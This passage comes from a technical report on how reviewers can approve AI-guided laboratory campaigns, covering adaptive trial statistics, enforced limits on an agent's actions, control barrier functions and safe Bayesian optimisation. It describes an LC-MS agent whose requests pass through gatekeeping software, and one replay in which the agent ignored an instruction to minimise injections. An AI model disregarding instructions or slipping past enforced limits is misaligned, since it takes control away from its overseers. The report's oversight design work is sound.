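Suppose a laboratory compares a new catalyst with an old one, and the two are in fact equally good. It collects data in five equal batches. After each batch it computes $Z$, the difference in all the data so far divided by its standard error, and it announces a discovery if $Z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. A single test of this kind gives a false positive 5% of the time. If $B_1, \dots, B_5$ are the standardised results of the separate batches, then

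$$Z_k = \frac{B_1+\dots+B_k}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad P\big(|Z_k| > 1.96 \text{ for some } k \le 5\big) \approx 0.142.$$

Five looks raise the false-positive rate to about 14%. Five tests on separate data would have raised it to 23%, but the looks share much of their data, so their results tend to agree. Two looks give 8%, ten give 19% and twenty give 25%. If the laboratory never stops looking, the rate approaches 100%.

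A reviewer who approves each batch separately is badly placed to prevent this. The error rate depends on the whole pattern of looks at the data, including those the laboratory would have taken if the results had been different, and the reviewer can't see that pattern in a single request. Each request for one more batch to settle a close result is sensible on its own.

A boundary set in advance solves the problem by requiring stronger evidence at each look. Statisticians commonly use Pocock's boundary (1977), which stays level, or O'Brien and Fleming's (1979), which starts very high and falls.

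| Look | Uncorrected | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 |
| False-positive rate | 14% | 5% | 5% |

To keep an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the laboratory must be ready to collect about 23% more data under Pocock's boundary than with a single test, or about 3% more under O'Brien and Fleming's. The laboratory often stops well before reaching that maximum.

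The laboratory has to choose its boundary before it sees the data. If $Z$ is 2.5 at the first look, Pocock's boundary allows a discovery and the other does not. If $Z$ reaches 2.1 only at the last look, the reverse is true. A laboratory that picks whichever boundary suits its results has two chances to claim a discovery, which raises its error rate above 5%.

Adaptation distorts estimates as well as tests. According to FDA's E20 draft, if the treatment with the best interim result is chosen, the estimate of its effect will be too high on average. This bias can be large in a laboratory that screens many candidates. If ten materials are equally good and each measurement has a standard error of 1 unit, the material with the highest measurement will look, on average, about 1.5 units better than it is.

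Many Bayesian statisticians would object that none of this should matter. In the formula for a trajectory's probability at the start of this report, the factors for the rule, $\pi(x_t \mid h_{t-1})$, do not contain the unknown facts $\theta$. They therefore cancel when Bayes' rule turns the results into a posterior:

$$p(\theta \mid h_T) \propto p(\theta) \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid \theta, x_t, h_{t-1}).$$

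Someone who trusts the prior and the world model can interpret the results without knowing why the laboratory stopped. This weakens the case for prespecification in laboratories that use their results only to guide their own next steps. But it requires every choice to depend only on the recorded history. If a reviewer refuses an experiment because of a smell that nobody wrote down, the refusal carries information about $\theta$. A reader who does not share the prior may still want to know how often the laboratory's procedure produces false discoveries. The E20 draft holds Bayesian trials to the same principles as other trials, although it notes that that section has not been fully agreed.

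### The 2026 exchange in Clinical Trials

Baas and colleagues argue for prespecified adaptation on the grounds that researchers can foresee some uncertainties. Their main example is a trial whose planners misjudge how much patients vary. Suppose researchers want to detect a difference of 5 points on a symptom scale and expect a standard deviation of 10. They need 63 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the standard deviation is really 14, the chance falls to about 52%, and they need 124 patients per group to return to 80%.

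Under a fixed design, researchers who underestimate the variation between patients can either finish a trial with little better than an even chance of detecting a real effect or improvise a rescue. Under an adaptive design, they re-estimate the variation after the first 63 patients per group and extend the trial by a formula in the protocol. They don't need to know which patients received the drug, so their hopes for it can't influence the extension. To suggest that the problem is widespread, Baas and colleagues cite a finding that most Cochrane reviews, which pool trials on a medical question, rest entirely on trials too small to be reliable. They concede that wrong guesses about variation explain only some unknown part of this.

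The statisticians Colin Begg, Stephen Senn and Janet Wittes each published a commentary. *Rejoinder* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2026) summarises the objections and answers them, so it presents the critics' views as their opponents understood them.

On this account, Begg objects that fixed trials are a straw man because planned interim looks are now everywhere. Baas and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found such designs in only 74 of 54,752 registered trials. Their other figure supports them less, since 576 of 1,772 trials in leading journals before 2005, about a third, used a monitoring committee or interim analyses. That sample is now more than twenty years old, and registries may fail to record many interim looks. Begg may well be right about large, prominent trials.

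Begg also objects that prespecification sets a design "in stone" and leaves too little to a committee's judgement. Baas and colleagues reply that they never asked for a protocol that anticipates everything. They think a committee should still handle truly unforeseen problems, but that researchers who already know their estimate of patient variation is unreliable have no excuse for leaving that problem to the committee. This seems right, but it leaves open how many of a study's problems researchers can foresee, and a chemist exploring unfamiliar compounds may foresee very few.

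Wittes worries about the load on monitoring committees, which must understand a complicated design while watching for harm. The reply accepts that adaptive designs are harder to follow and asks experienced statisticians to explain them clearly. But it says the committee need not reassess the algorithm's statistical merits midway, since its job is to oversee a plan that others have already examined. That shifts the burden to whoever reviews the plan at the start, and Begg doubts that the ethics community has the "bandwidth" to evaluate technical designs. The reply to Begg is that complexity does not excuse poor practice and calls for closer collaboration, but it does not identify who will do the work. University safety committees asked to approve a search algorithm would face the same shortage, probably more severely.

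Senn separates designs that change the proportion of patients on each treatment from those that do not. Baas and colleagues consider this too simple as a definition, because a constant proportion guarantees neither validity nor efficiency. But the distinction does identify a real hazard for laboratories. Suppose two identical materials, A and B, are being compared, and the instrument's readings drift up by 1 unit halfway through the campaign. In the first half, the software makes 50 measurements of each material. In the second, it makes 90 of A and 10 of B because A scored higher early on by chance. A much larger share of A's readings are then inflated, and A appears 0.48 units better. The E20 draft describes the same danger in trials whose patients become healthier over time.

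The sharpest disagreement is about ethics. Begg calls it "explicitly unethical" to shift patients towards the treatment that is doing better while the trial continues, because randomisation requires genuine uncertainty. Baas and colleagues respond that uncertainty need not be evenly balanced. They argue that if 40% of experts may properly prescribe a treatment to their own patients, a trial may properly assign it with some probability. This dispute does not apply to catalyst experiments, which involve no patients.

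### How far a committee may depart from the rule

A reviewer who approves a rule also has to decide what happens when someone wants to break it. FDA's 2019 guidance accepts that monitoring committees may occasionally depart from the planned algorithm after considering all the data, as Mezher reported in *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Adaptive Trial Designs* (2019). Sponsors who want to allow this should say so in the plan, list the factors that might lead to a departure, and choose statistical methods that do not depend on strict adherence to the algorithm.

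Such methods exist. In a two-stage trial, statisticians can compute a separate test statistic from each stage's patients and combine them with weights fixed in advance:

$$Z = w_1 Z_1 + w_2 Z_2, \qquad w_1^2 + w_2^2 = 1.$$

If the drug does nothing, $Z_2$ has the same distribution however large the committee makes the second stage, because that stage uses new patients. The false-positive rate of the combined test therefore stays at 5% even if the committee ignores the planned formula for the sample size.

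Berry Consultants (2025), a firm that designs adaptive trials, objects to how far the E20 draft takes this idea. Its statisticians counted 25 uses of the word "anticipated", mostly in phrases such as "anticipated rule", and complained that readers can't tell whether a design is prespecified or just a range of options. They note that nobody would call equal randomisation an "anticipated" feature of an ordinary trial. They would let a committee override the rule when safety or scientific integrity requires it, but would record this as a deviation from the design. The committee would check that the rule was still appropriate, but would not decide at each interim analysis whether to apply it.

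They also want the draft to acknowledge the drawbacks of flexibility. One is that the weights above can make a trial less efficient. Suppose a trial plans two stages of 100 patients with equal weights, and the committee enlarges the second stage to 300. Each second-stage patient then counts for less than each first-stage patient, and the 400 patients provide only as much evidence as about 373 would with ideal weights. Tests that must stay valid under many possible departures can be even less efficient.

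Baas and colleagues take a similar position to Berry Consultants. They argue that a committee that departs from the algorithm without a clear safety reason can inflate the error rate and leave regulators with data they cannot interpret. A Berry Consultants employee co-wrote the original article, and both groups have a professional stake in adaptive designs. FDA and the E20 drafters give the committee more discretion, mainly because weighing benefits against risks is hard to reduce to a formula.

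Some departures from an approved rule are much safer than others. The E20 draft recommends nonbinding futility rules, under which a committee may continue a trial even when it looks hopeless. Statisticians set the threshold for success as if the trial could never stop for futility, so ignoring the rule can't add false positives. Stopping early without claiming success can't add them either. A laboratory's reviewer can therefore let almost anybody halt a campaign without adding false positives, but should be much stricter about who may extend it or change its target.

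For other departures, Berry Consultants' approach seems better suited to laboratories. If the approved policy allows unspecified human overrides, the reviewer has again approved an unwritten rule. Recording each override as a deviation at least leaves a list that someone can examine.

### What the E20 draft would fix in advance

The draft sets out what sponsors should document before a confirmatory trial begins. Most of the items have an obvious counterpart in an AI-guided laboratory.

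| Settled before the trial | Laboratory counterpart |
|---|---|
| Number and timing of interim analyses | How often the software updates its model and chooses again |
| What may change, and the anticipated rule for changing it | The code, model version and instructions |
| Smallest and largest sample size | Fewest and most experiments |
| Every treatment or patient group that the trial might select | Every material or condition that the software might select |
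| Methods for the interim and final analyses | The test that a material must pass to count as a success |
| Who sees interim results and who acts on them | Who can pause the software or alter its settings |
| Operating characteristics | Results of simulated campaigns |

The sponsor may keep some details of the rule in a restricted document. If a trial's staff know the formula for its sample size and then learn the new size, they can work backwards to the interim result, and knowing that result may change how they recruit or treat patients. After the trial, the sponsor must report whether the committee followed the rule and explain any departure.

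Members of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) released the draft E20 guideline for comment on 25 June 2025. The European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline* includes requests for a clear definition of "interim analysis" and for firmer expectations on version control and auditing of digital systems. E20 was still a draft in mid-2026. The finalised guideline listed in Swissmedic's report on the council's June 2026 Assembly, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*, was an annex on good clinical practice. The Assembly met again in Prague on 17 and 18 November. Coverage by GMP Publishing and in RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* led with the adoption of Q1, a guideline on drug stability. Without confirmation that members also adopted E20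 there, the 2025 text is best treated as a draft.

### Where the comparison with trials fails

Listing every option in advance is realistic in a clinical trial because there are few of them. In an HPV vaccine trial that FDA describes, the interim analysis was used to choose among three dose formulations, and a reviewer could consider each one. A laboratory that mixes five ingredients in steps of 5% has 10,626 possible recipes, or 106,260 possible experiments if it can bake each recipe at ten temperatures. If a language-model agent can also order new ingredients, no one can write a complete list of options in advance.

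E20 also advises sponsors to limit the number and complexity of adaptations in confirmatory trials. Berry Consultants thinks this advice is too sweeping. Even an unusually adaptive trial, though, adapts slowly by laboratory standards. PREVAIL II, an Ebola trial, had an interim analysis after every two patients, but no action was taken until each group had at least 12. Many self-driving laboratories choose the next experiment after every result.

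An unreadable rule most weakens the argument that a committee can examine the rule before approving it. A committee member can check the O'Brien-Fleming boundary against a table of five numbers, but nobody can check a neural network's choices this way.

The statistical argument holds up better. A two-stage test works however the first stage chose its candidate, as long as the second stage uses fresh data and a test fixed beforehand. A laboratory can therefore let an unreadable program search however it likes, then take the best material it finds and measure it again 20 times against a written standard. The false-positive rate for that final claim is 5%, even if the search examined 100,000 recipes, as long as the laboratory gets only one attempt. If the agent can test a second candidate whenever the first fails, the problem of repeated looks returns. Remeasuring also doesn't make the search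 safer, because the search has already run.

Most laboratory campaigns are closer to exploratory trials, for which the E20 draft requires less. For example, in a trial that gradually raises the dose to find a tolerable level, the protocol may need to describe only general principles for adapting. Doctors in such a trial must weigh side effects that no model predicted, and a separate trial will usually test the findings later. Berry Consultants wants this passage removed because early research and confirmatory research have such different needs. A laboratory that relied on the passage would be asking its reviewer to approve something looser than a decision rule, with people still judging the results as they arrive.

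## The case for approving limits and leaving the choices inside them open

A reviewer who can't read a rule may not need to. If every experiment inside some boundary would be acceptable whatever had happened before it, the reviewer can approve the boundary and ignore the software that chooses within it. Write $A$ for the set of experiments inside the approved limits. The reviewer then has one condition to check:

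$$\text{every } x \in A \text{ is acceptable after every history that experiments in } A \text{ can produce.}$$

If the condition holds, any rule that stays inside $A$ is acceptable, whether the choices come from a neural network, a language model or a person picking at random. Changing the model requires no new review, just as it requires none under individual approval. The limits in the temperature search allow 32,760 sequences, but a reviewer concerned only about heat can approve them all if the vessel can withstand setting 15 without an earlier run as a guide.

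Le Cong, a Stanford researcher and co-founder of LabOS, described a simple version of this approach to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News. People would set the objectives and constraints, and AI would handle the routine execution under the instruction "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." That is a sensible default, but a language model may not follow the instruction. A Toronto laboratory instead put its limits in separate software that the agent could not change.

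### The Toronto campaign

Liu and colleagues tested their system on a known reaction that joins two molecules of p-toluidine into a dye. The agent proposed a screen of six oxidant systems at four strengths, plus four controls. Chemists reviewed the design, and people prepared the 28 wells by hand. The agent then chose the first well to inject into a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry instrument, which separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass. It interpreted each result before choosing the next well.

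The researcher approved the campaign once. The agent drafted a set of limits from the researcher's request and presented them on a card with buttons to approve or deny them. The card fixed the objective, the metric, the instrument method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the wells the agent could use. A separate switch let the agent act, and an emergency stop overrode both. The agent had no direct access to the instrument. Software on the laboratory's server compared each of the agent's requests with the approved limits, and a second program on the instrument's own computer checked the method and whether the instrument was free.

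In the main campaign room, the agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them.

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The researcher had not yet switched on agent execution | 1 |
| The experiment already had a campaign | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

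The agent's longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours 27 minutes, during which it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. This is decent evidence that one approval can cover a long unattended run. It is weaker evidence that the limits would stop an agent that tried to exceed them, because none of the 12 refusals involved a forbidden well, an unapproved method or an injection over budget. All 12 came in the first 52 minutes, so at least seven and a half hours of the unattended stretch had no refusals.

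About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign record, and the software enforced it without formal approval. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, which the old limit would have allowed. Another 12 injections, 11 of them before the approval, ran outside the campaign and did not count towards its limit. The plate therefore had 32 injections in total, 12 more than a reviewer would have expected if they thought the original limit covered the whole plate.

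Potassium permanganate at the highest strength gave the most product. The best wells of the next three oxidant systems reached 6.8% to 8.2% of its response. Two wells never gave usable data, and the agent flagged both as probable failed transfers. Three organic chemists judged the agent's identification of the product sound, and an independent analysis of the same measurements identified the same best condition.

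### How the budget changed the search

The researcher had ordered that every well be measured, so the campaign could not show how good the agent's choices are when it has to leave some wells out. To test this, Liu and colleagues replayed the campaign 23 times with a simulated instrument, which returned the stored measurement for a well only when the agent selected that well. They tried nine injection budgets, with one replay each at 20 and 28 injections and three at each of the other seven.

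The agent never identified the best well with 1 or 2 injections, did so in two out of three replays with 4, and always did with 8 or more. A random choice of 8 wells would include the best one only 29% of the time. With 12 or more injections, the agent also recovered the full ranking of the six oxidant systems. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that random choice is a weak baseline, and they did not compare the agent with Bayesian optimisation or even a fixed schedule.

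In the single replay at 28 injections, mentioned earlier, the agent went through the plate in order, even though the prompt for these replays included an instruction to minimise injections. In this one run, raising the ceiling seems to have changed the agent's behaviour more than that instruction did. Liu and colleagues conclude that an expert should set the budget deliberately and state whether the campaign's goal is speed or coverage.

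A safety officer can ignore all this because every well was acceptable in any order. It matters to a funder paying for instrument time, though, because limits rule out unacceptable experiments but don't ensure that the permitted ones are well chosen.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap in their checks, which are "operational rather than chemical". The checks control which requests reach the instrument but don't assess whether an experiment is hazardous. That was enough here because the agent could only choose among finished samples, so the worst it could do was waste some instrument time and a fraction of a microlitre of liquid. Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign, and by design it lets an injection already on the instrument finish. Liu and colleagues next want the agent to choose which reaction to prepare. The same six items on the approval card would then have to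 keep people safe, and they suggest adding a chemical hazard assessment before approval.

### Limits on the state of the laboratory

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework from a group of Chinese institutes and universities, sets limits on the condition of the laboratory as well as on the requests it accepts. It borrows the operational design domain from automated driving, where the term means the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself. Let $z$ be the state of the laboratory: temperatures, pressures, the positions of robots, the stock and location of materials, and how far each procedure has got. The domain is the set of states that satisfy every constraint on a list:

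$$D = \{\, z : c_i(z) \le 0,\ \ i = 1,\dots,m \,\}.$$

For example, $c_1(z) = T - 80$ keeps a reactor at or below 80°C.

Staying inside $D$ takes more than a thermometer and an off switch, because a reactor at 79°C may be heating too fast to stop. *Safe-SDL* therefore uses a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the reactor may approach the boundary. Write $b = 80 - T$ for the remaining margin. The software accepts a command only if

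$$\frac{db}{dt} \ge -\gamma b.$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.1 per minute, the reactor may heat by up to 2°C per minute at 60°C, by up to 0.1°C per minute at 79°C and not at all at 80°C. If the AI planner's command would exceed the limit, the software substitutes the closest command that meets the condition, regardless of which planner issued the original or why.

The method works only if some command can always slow the approach to a limit, and none can once a reaction gives off heat faster than the cooling can remove it. *Safe-SDL* therefore also has the software simulate each operation before running it and check the whole path from the current state to the intended one. In the paper's example, a planner proposes adding a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a spike to 300°C, and the software rejects the request. The planner then proposes adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the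 software accepts. Limits on materials and total quantities would not have distinguished the two plans. The paper gives no measurements for this case and leaves deployment results to later versions, so the example is better read as an illustration than as a test.

Simulation also requires some of the prediction that limits were supposed to make unnecessary. The reviewer still doesn't have to understand how the planner chooses, but they do have to trust a model of the chemistry for the length of one operation. That may not be much to ask for a familiar reaction, but for a new one, *Safe-SDL* recommends conservative assumptions about how much heat it could release.

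### Limits that grow with the data

Fixed limits confine a laboratory to conditions that people have already characterised, as *Safe-SDL* itself notes, and this restricts a laboratory meant to explore. Safe Bayesian optimisation starts with a small set of conditions known to be safe and enlarges it as results arrive. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) places this method at the conservative end of those available. Where a failed experiment is only an inconvenience, a laboratory can use an ordinary constrained search, which may break limits along the way as long as its final answer respects them.

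The best-known safe method is SafeOpt, from 2015. The user chooses a safety measure $f(x)$ for each experiment $x$ and a threshold $\tau$ that $f(x)$ must never fall below. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) gives the example of a reactor whose temperature must never exceed a critical value. Here, $f(x)$ could be how many degrees the reactor's peak temperature stays below that value, and $\tau$ could be 10.

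After each experiment, the software fits a statistical model that gives a best estimate $\mu_t(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_t(x)$ for every setting. From these it computes a pessimistic estimate, $\ell_t(x) = \mu_t(x) - \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x)$, and keeps the tightest bounds it has found so far. It then enlarges the safe set:

$$S_t = \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \{\, x' : \ell_t(x) - L\, d(x,x') \ge \tau \,\}.$$

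$d(x,x')$ is the distance between two settings, and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant, the most that $f$ can change per unit of distance. Within $S_t$, the software identifies the settings that might be best and those that might enlarge the set, then runs the one whose value of $f$ is most uncertain.

Suppose the pessimistic estimate of headroom at setting 6 is 34 degrees, and $L$ is 8 degrees per setting. The headroom at setting 9 is then at least 34 − 24 = 10 degrees, so settings 7, 8 and 9 all join the safe set. Setting 10 can't be added without more data. The reviewer in the last section who refused any jump of more than 4 settings was using a crude form of this rule, with a limit that stayed the same whatever the margin.

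The guarantee covers the whole campaign:

$$P\big(f(x_t) \ge \tau \ \text{for every } t \ge 1\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves a theorem of this kind for several safety measures at once. With $\delta$ at 1%, the chance of even one unsafe experiment is at most 1%, whether the campaign runs for 20 experiments or 20,000, so nobody has to divide a risk budget among them. The guarantee also supports the argument for limits because, as Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) observe in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, once the safe set $S_t$ contains only safe settings, nothing else in the algorithm can break the constraint. A language model could pick the settings from $S_t$ with the same protection.

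### The smoothness that nobody can measure

All of this depends on how smooth $f$ is. If the headroom in the example can really fall by 15 degrees per setting, then setting 9 could overshoot the critical temperature by 11 degrees, and the software would have classified it as safe. If the chemists guard against this by choosing $L = 40$, even setting 7 fails the test and the search never leaves setting 6.

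SafeOpt needs a second smoothness figure to compute $\beta_t$, which controls how pessimistic the estimates are. This figure is an upper bound on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The norm roughly measures how jagged the function is by the standards of the chosen statistical model. According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, most practical applications set $\beta$ to a constant such as 2 or 3 instead of finding this bound, which often invalidates the guarantee.

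To measure how often this can lead to unsafe runs, Fiedler and colleagues generated a function whose norm they knew and ran SafeOpt on it 10,000 times in each of three ways. With $\delta$ at 0.01, a valid guarantee allows about 100 unsafe runs in each set of 10,000.

| How the software set $\beta_t$ | Runs with a safety violation, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| A constant, 2 | 2,862 |
| The proper formula, with too low a bound on the norm | 1,338 |
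| The proper formula, with the true norm | 0 |

The theorem's guarantee held in the last row only because the researchers had built the function themselves and so knew its norm. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) went through the many mathematical expressions for the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper bound. A deliberately cautious guess doesn't solve the problem either, because too high a bound can stop the search from expanding, and nobody has a feel for what a cautious value would be. The paper concludes that safety depends on this bound and that it is "not possible to ensure" that algorithms of this type are safe in practice.

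Their remedy, called LoSBO, drops the norm and relies on two figures with a plain meaning: the Lipschitz constant $L$ and the largest possible measurement error $E$. If an experiment at $x_t$ gives the reading $y_t$, the true value there is at least $y_t - E$. So every setting $x$ with

$$y_t - E - L\,d(x_t,x) \ge \tau$$

is safe, with certainty and not just high probability, provided the two figures are right. The statistical model still guides the search, but a bad model can no longer make it unsafe.

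Critics reply that people rarely know $L$ either. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) makes this point and adds that the worst-case value is typically so large that the safe set can't expand. Estimating $L$ from data is circular, because the experiments that would reveal it already have to be safe.

Two more recent papers present methods meant to work without a guessed constant. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) estimate the norm during the campaign by generating random functions that fit the results so far. They tested this on a function with a norm of 5. SafeOpt made unsafe choices with a guess of 1, and with a guess of 25 it stayed safe but did not find the optimum in the time allowed. Their own method stayed safe and found the optimum. In a separate check on 200 functions, it underestimated the norm only twice. But the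 proof assumes that the real function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions, and the researchers acknowledge that this assumption replaces the old guess.

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) drops both smoothness figures. The software draws many random functions consistent with the data and uses their highest and lowest values as its bounds, so it can allow for sudden jumps. It tuned the controller of a real pendulum without a safety violation. The user must still supply a realistic way to generate the random functions. The theorem also covers each step separately, so with a 1% chance of failure at each of 20 steps, the chance of a failure during the campaign could be as high as 20%.

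*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that nobody can certify a policy as safe without assuming something about the structure of the unknown system. But a reviewer can choose an assumption they are able to question. A chemist can dispute "no more than 8 degrees per setting" by pointing to a heat balance or a similar reaction, while very few safety officers could assess a norm of 5. For that reason, LoSBO looks like the best of these methods for approval, even if its constant is hard to determine.

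Unfortunately, the assumption is likely to be weakest near dangerous settings. In an example from Tokmak and Krishnan's paper, a system's deviation from its target is multiplied by $a$ at every step. With $a = 0.9999$, a deviation of 1 shrinks to about 0.007 after 50,000 steps. With $a = 1.0001$, it grows to about 148. Similarly, a reactor can behave smoothly over a wide range of settings and then go into thermal runaway over a very narrow one. An $L$ estimated from the smooth range would be far too small.

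### Hazards that depend on what came before

According to *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025), SafeOpt also keeps only the overlap of all its confidence intervals so far, so its bounds never widen and its safe set cannot shrink. This is reasonable when the safety of a setting never changes, but it should worry a laboratory, where seals wear and deposits build up. If setting 9 was safe on Monday, the software still lists it as safe on Friday, after 300 more runs on the same seal.

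Limits on the present state have the same weakness. Suppose a reactor's temperature must stay below 60°C and each dose of a reagent must not exceed 5 mL. Each dose heats the mixture by 8°C when it reacts. At 20°C the reaction hardly starts, so unreacted reagent accumulates. The software adds ten doses, and each one meets both limits because the thermometer still reads 20°C. When the reaction starts, it can heat the mixture by 80°C.

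The reviewer can fix this without reading the software's rule, by adding one quantity to the state. If $a$ is the number of doses that have not yet reacted, the limit becomes

$$T + 8a \le 60.$$

At 20°C this allows five doses and blocks the sixth. The variable $a$ records the only part of the history that matters here. The domain in *Safe-SDL* can include such variables, since its state already covers material inventories and the progress of procedures. The Toronto software also used history. Its injection budget relied on a count of past injections, and six of the 12 refusals were for requests that repeated an earlier one or involved a well already in the queue.

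A thermometer can't measure $a$, though, so the software has to calculate it from the doses added and a model of how fast they react. An error in the record therefore becomes an error in the limit. *Safe-SDL* describes an AI-directed synthesis that made an unwanted by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The mass spectrometer could not tell them apart, so the system recorded a success, carried on to the next reactions and ended up with a complex mixture. Nobody was hurt, but any limit on which materials may be combined would have checked the compound named in the record and missed the by-product in the flask. The remedy was to add a second kind of measurement that could distinguish the two compounds.

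Some histories are harder to reduce to a number. A laboratory can track the contents of its waste drums and the hours on each seal, but it has no sensor for the knowledge gained from a series of harmless measurements. In principle, the reviewer could include the entire history in the state, but would then have to specify which experiments are acceptable after each possible history, which is the function $\rho(h,x)$ from the previous section. Writing that out could take as much work as reading the software's rule, whereas the main advantage of limits was that they are short.

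### What the reviewer knows about the inside

*Safe-SDL* reviews the kinds of incidents that automated laboratories have reported, including overheated reactions, robot collisions and incompatible reagents. It finds that they typically reveal gaps in the specified domain, missing sensors or poor checking of AI-written procedures. A gap in the specified domain is a failure by whoever set the limits, and the software may have stayed within those limits.

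In Toronto, chemists had reviewed a design with only 28 wells, so they could realistically consider everything the agent might select. That becomes harder as the limits widen. A limit of "any three of these 20 reagents" allows 1,140 combinations before anyone chooses an amount or a temperature. A reviewer who knows each reagent well may never have thought about most of them together. One bad combination is enough to break the condition at the start of this section, and a search for the most vigorous reaction is more likely to find it than a random search.

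The agent in Toronto also drafted its own limits, which a person then had to approve. This saves time, but a reviewer may notice a wrong entry in a draft more easily than a missing one, such as the unreacted doses above. It would probably be safer for someone to list the hazards before seeing the agent's draft.

Limits approved for different laboratories can also overlap. *Safe-SDL* warns that when automated laboratories share materials or protocols, operations that are safe individually can create new risks in combination. Each reviewer may know their own laboratory thoroughly but be unable to see what the others are doing.

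A cautious reviewer can always narrow the limits until they cover only experiments the reviewer already understands. For routine work on familiar reactions, this rules out little useful work, and limits are probably the easiest form of approval to administer. For new chemistry, limits that narrow may exclude most of the experiments the laboratory was built to try.

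## How much of a campaign a reviewer can foresee

A reviewer who approves wide limits or an unfamiliar rule needs some idea of where the campaign will go. They might know every experiment the rule could select (the reachable set), how likely each sequence of experiments (trajectory) is, or which trajectory the laboratory will take.

In the temperature search, the reviewer knows the whole reachable set, because bisection can select any of the 15 settings and nothing else. But if all 16 answers are equally likely, so are the 16 possible trajectories, and the reviewer has only a 1 in 16 chance of predicting the right one. Anyone who could reliably predict the trajectory would already know the answer, and the laboratory would have no reason to run the search. It therefore seems unreasonable to require a reviewer to foresee the trajectory of an exploratory campaign.

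How much else a reviewer needs to foresee depends on the hazard. If setting 15 could burst the vessel, the reviewer can refuse the rule just because it could select that setting. If setting 15 only wears out the heating element, the reviewer needs to know how often the rule will select it.

### The chance of reaching setting 15

The formula at the start of this report gave the probability of a trajectory when the unknown facts are fixed. A reviewer doesn't know those facts, so they have to average over theories:

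$$p(h_T \mid \pi) = \sum_i P(i) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(x_t \mid h_{t-1})\; P_i(y_t \mid x_t, h_{t-1}).$$

As before, $P(i)$ is the probability of theory $i$, and $P_i$ is the probability that theory $i$ gives to each result.

The temperature search has 16 theories, one for each possible limit. If the limit is 14, the laboratory tests 8, 12 and 14, which work, and then 15, which fails. Every factor in the product is 1 under that theory, and at least one is 0 under each of the others, so this trajectory has probability 1/16. If the limit is 15, the laboratory tests the same four settings and all of them work. That trajectory also has probability 1/16. No other trajectory includes setting 15, so the chance of testing it is 1/8.

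This figure depends on all 16 answers being equally likely. Suppose the chemists instead think that each step up the heater, starting with the step to setting 1, has the same chance $q$ of leaving the reaction working. The laboratory tests setting 15 only if the reaction works at 14, which has probability $q^{14}$.

| Chance of surviving each step ($q$) | Chance of testing setting 15 |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.4% |
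| 0.90 | 23% |
| 0.95 | 49% |
| 0.99 | 87% |

Two experienced chemists could easily disagree about whether $q$ is 0.90 or 0.95, and the higher value doubles the chance of reaching the hottest setting, even though the rule is the same in every row. A reviewer who thinks 0.80 and 0.95 equally plausible should average the two resulting chances, which gives 27%. Averaging the two values of $q$ first and then applying the formula gives 15%, which is too low because it ignores how much more often the campaign reaches the hottest setting if $q$ is 0.95.

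### More histories than anyone can read

If each experiment has $k$ distinguishable results and the campaign runs for $T$ experiments, the number of histories after which the rule has to choose is

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots + k^{T-1} = \frac{k^T-1}{k-1}.$$

| Results per experiment | 4 experiments | 10 experiments | 25 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 1,023 | about 34 million |
| 3 | 40 | 29,524 | about 424 billion |
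| 10 | 1,111 | about 1.1 billion | about 10²⁴ |

The reachable set may not grow even when the number of possible histories does. If the chemists graded each reaction from 0 to 9 instead of recording "works" or "fails", a four-experiment search would have 1,111 histories instead of 15, but the menu would still have only 15 settings. A reviewer worried about single experiments can therefore learn more from the menu than from the rule. This no longer holds when an agent can add to the menu by ordering new ingredients.

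A simulation produces each history about as often as its world model predicts, so it can easily miss a rare one. With $q = 0.5$, the search reaches setting 15 in only 1 simulated campaign in 16,384, so a batch of 1,000 has a 94% chance of never reaching it. If the reaction is much hardier than the chemists think, the real campaign will probably reach setting 15. To find out what the rule does after successes at 8, 12 and 14, a reviewer should give it that history directly, however unlikely it seems.

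### What regulators ask of simulations

A drug company simulates an adaptive trial by choosing a scenario, such as a drug with no effect and patients who vary by a certain amount, and running the design many times on made-up patients. FDA's E20 draft sets out what the company should do when these simulations are critical to understanding the design.

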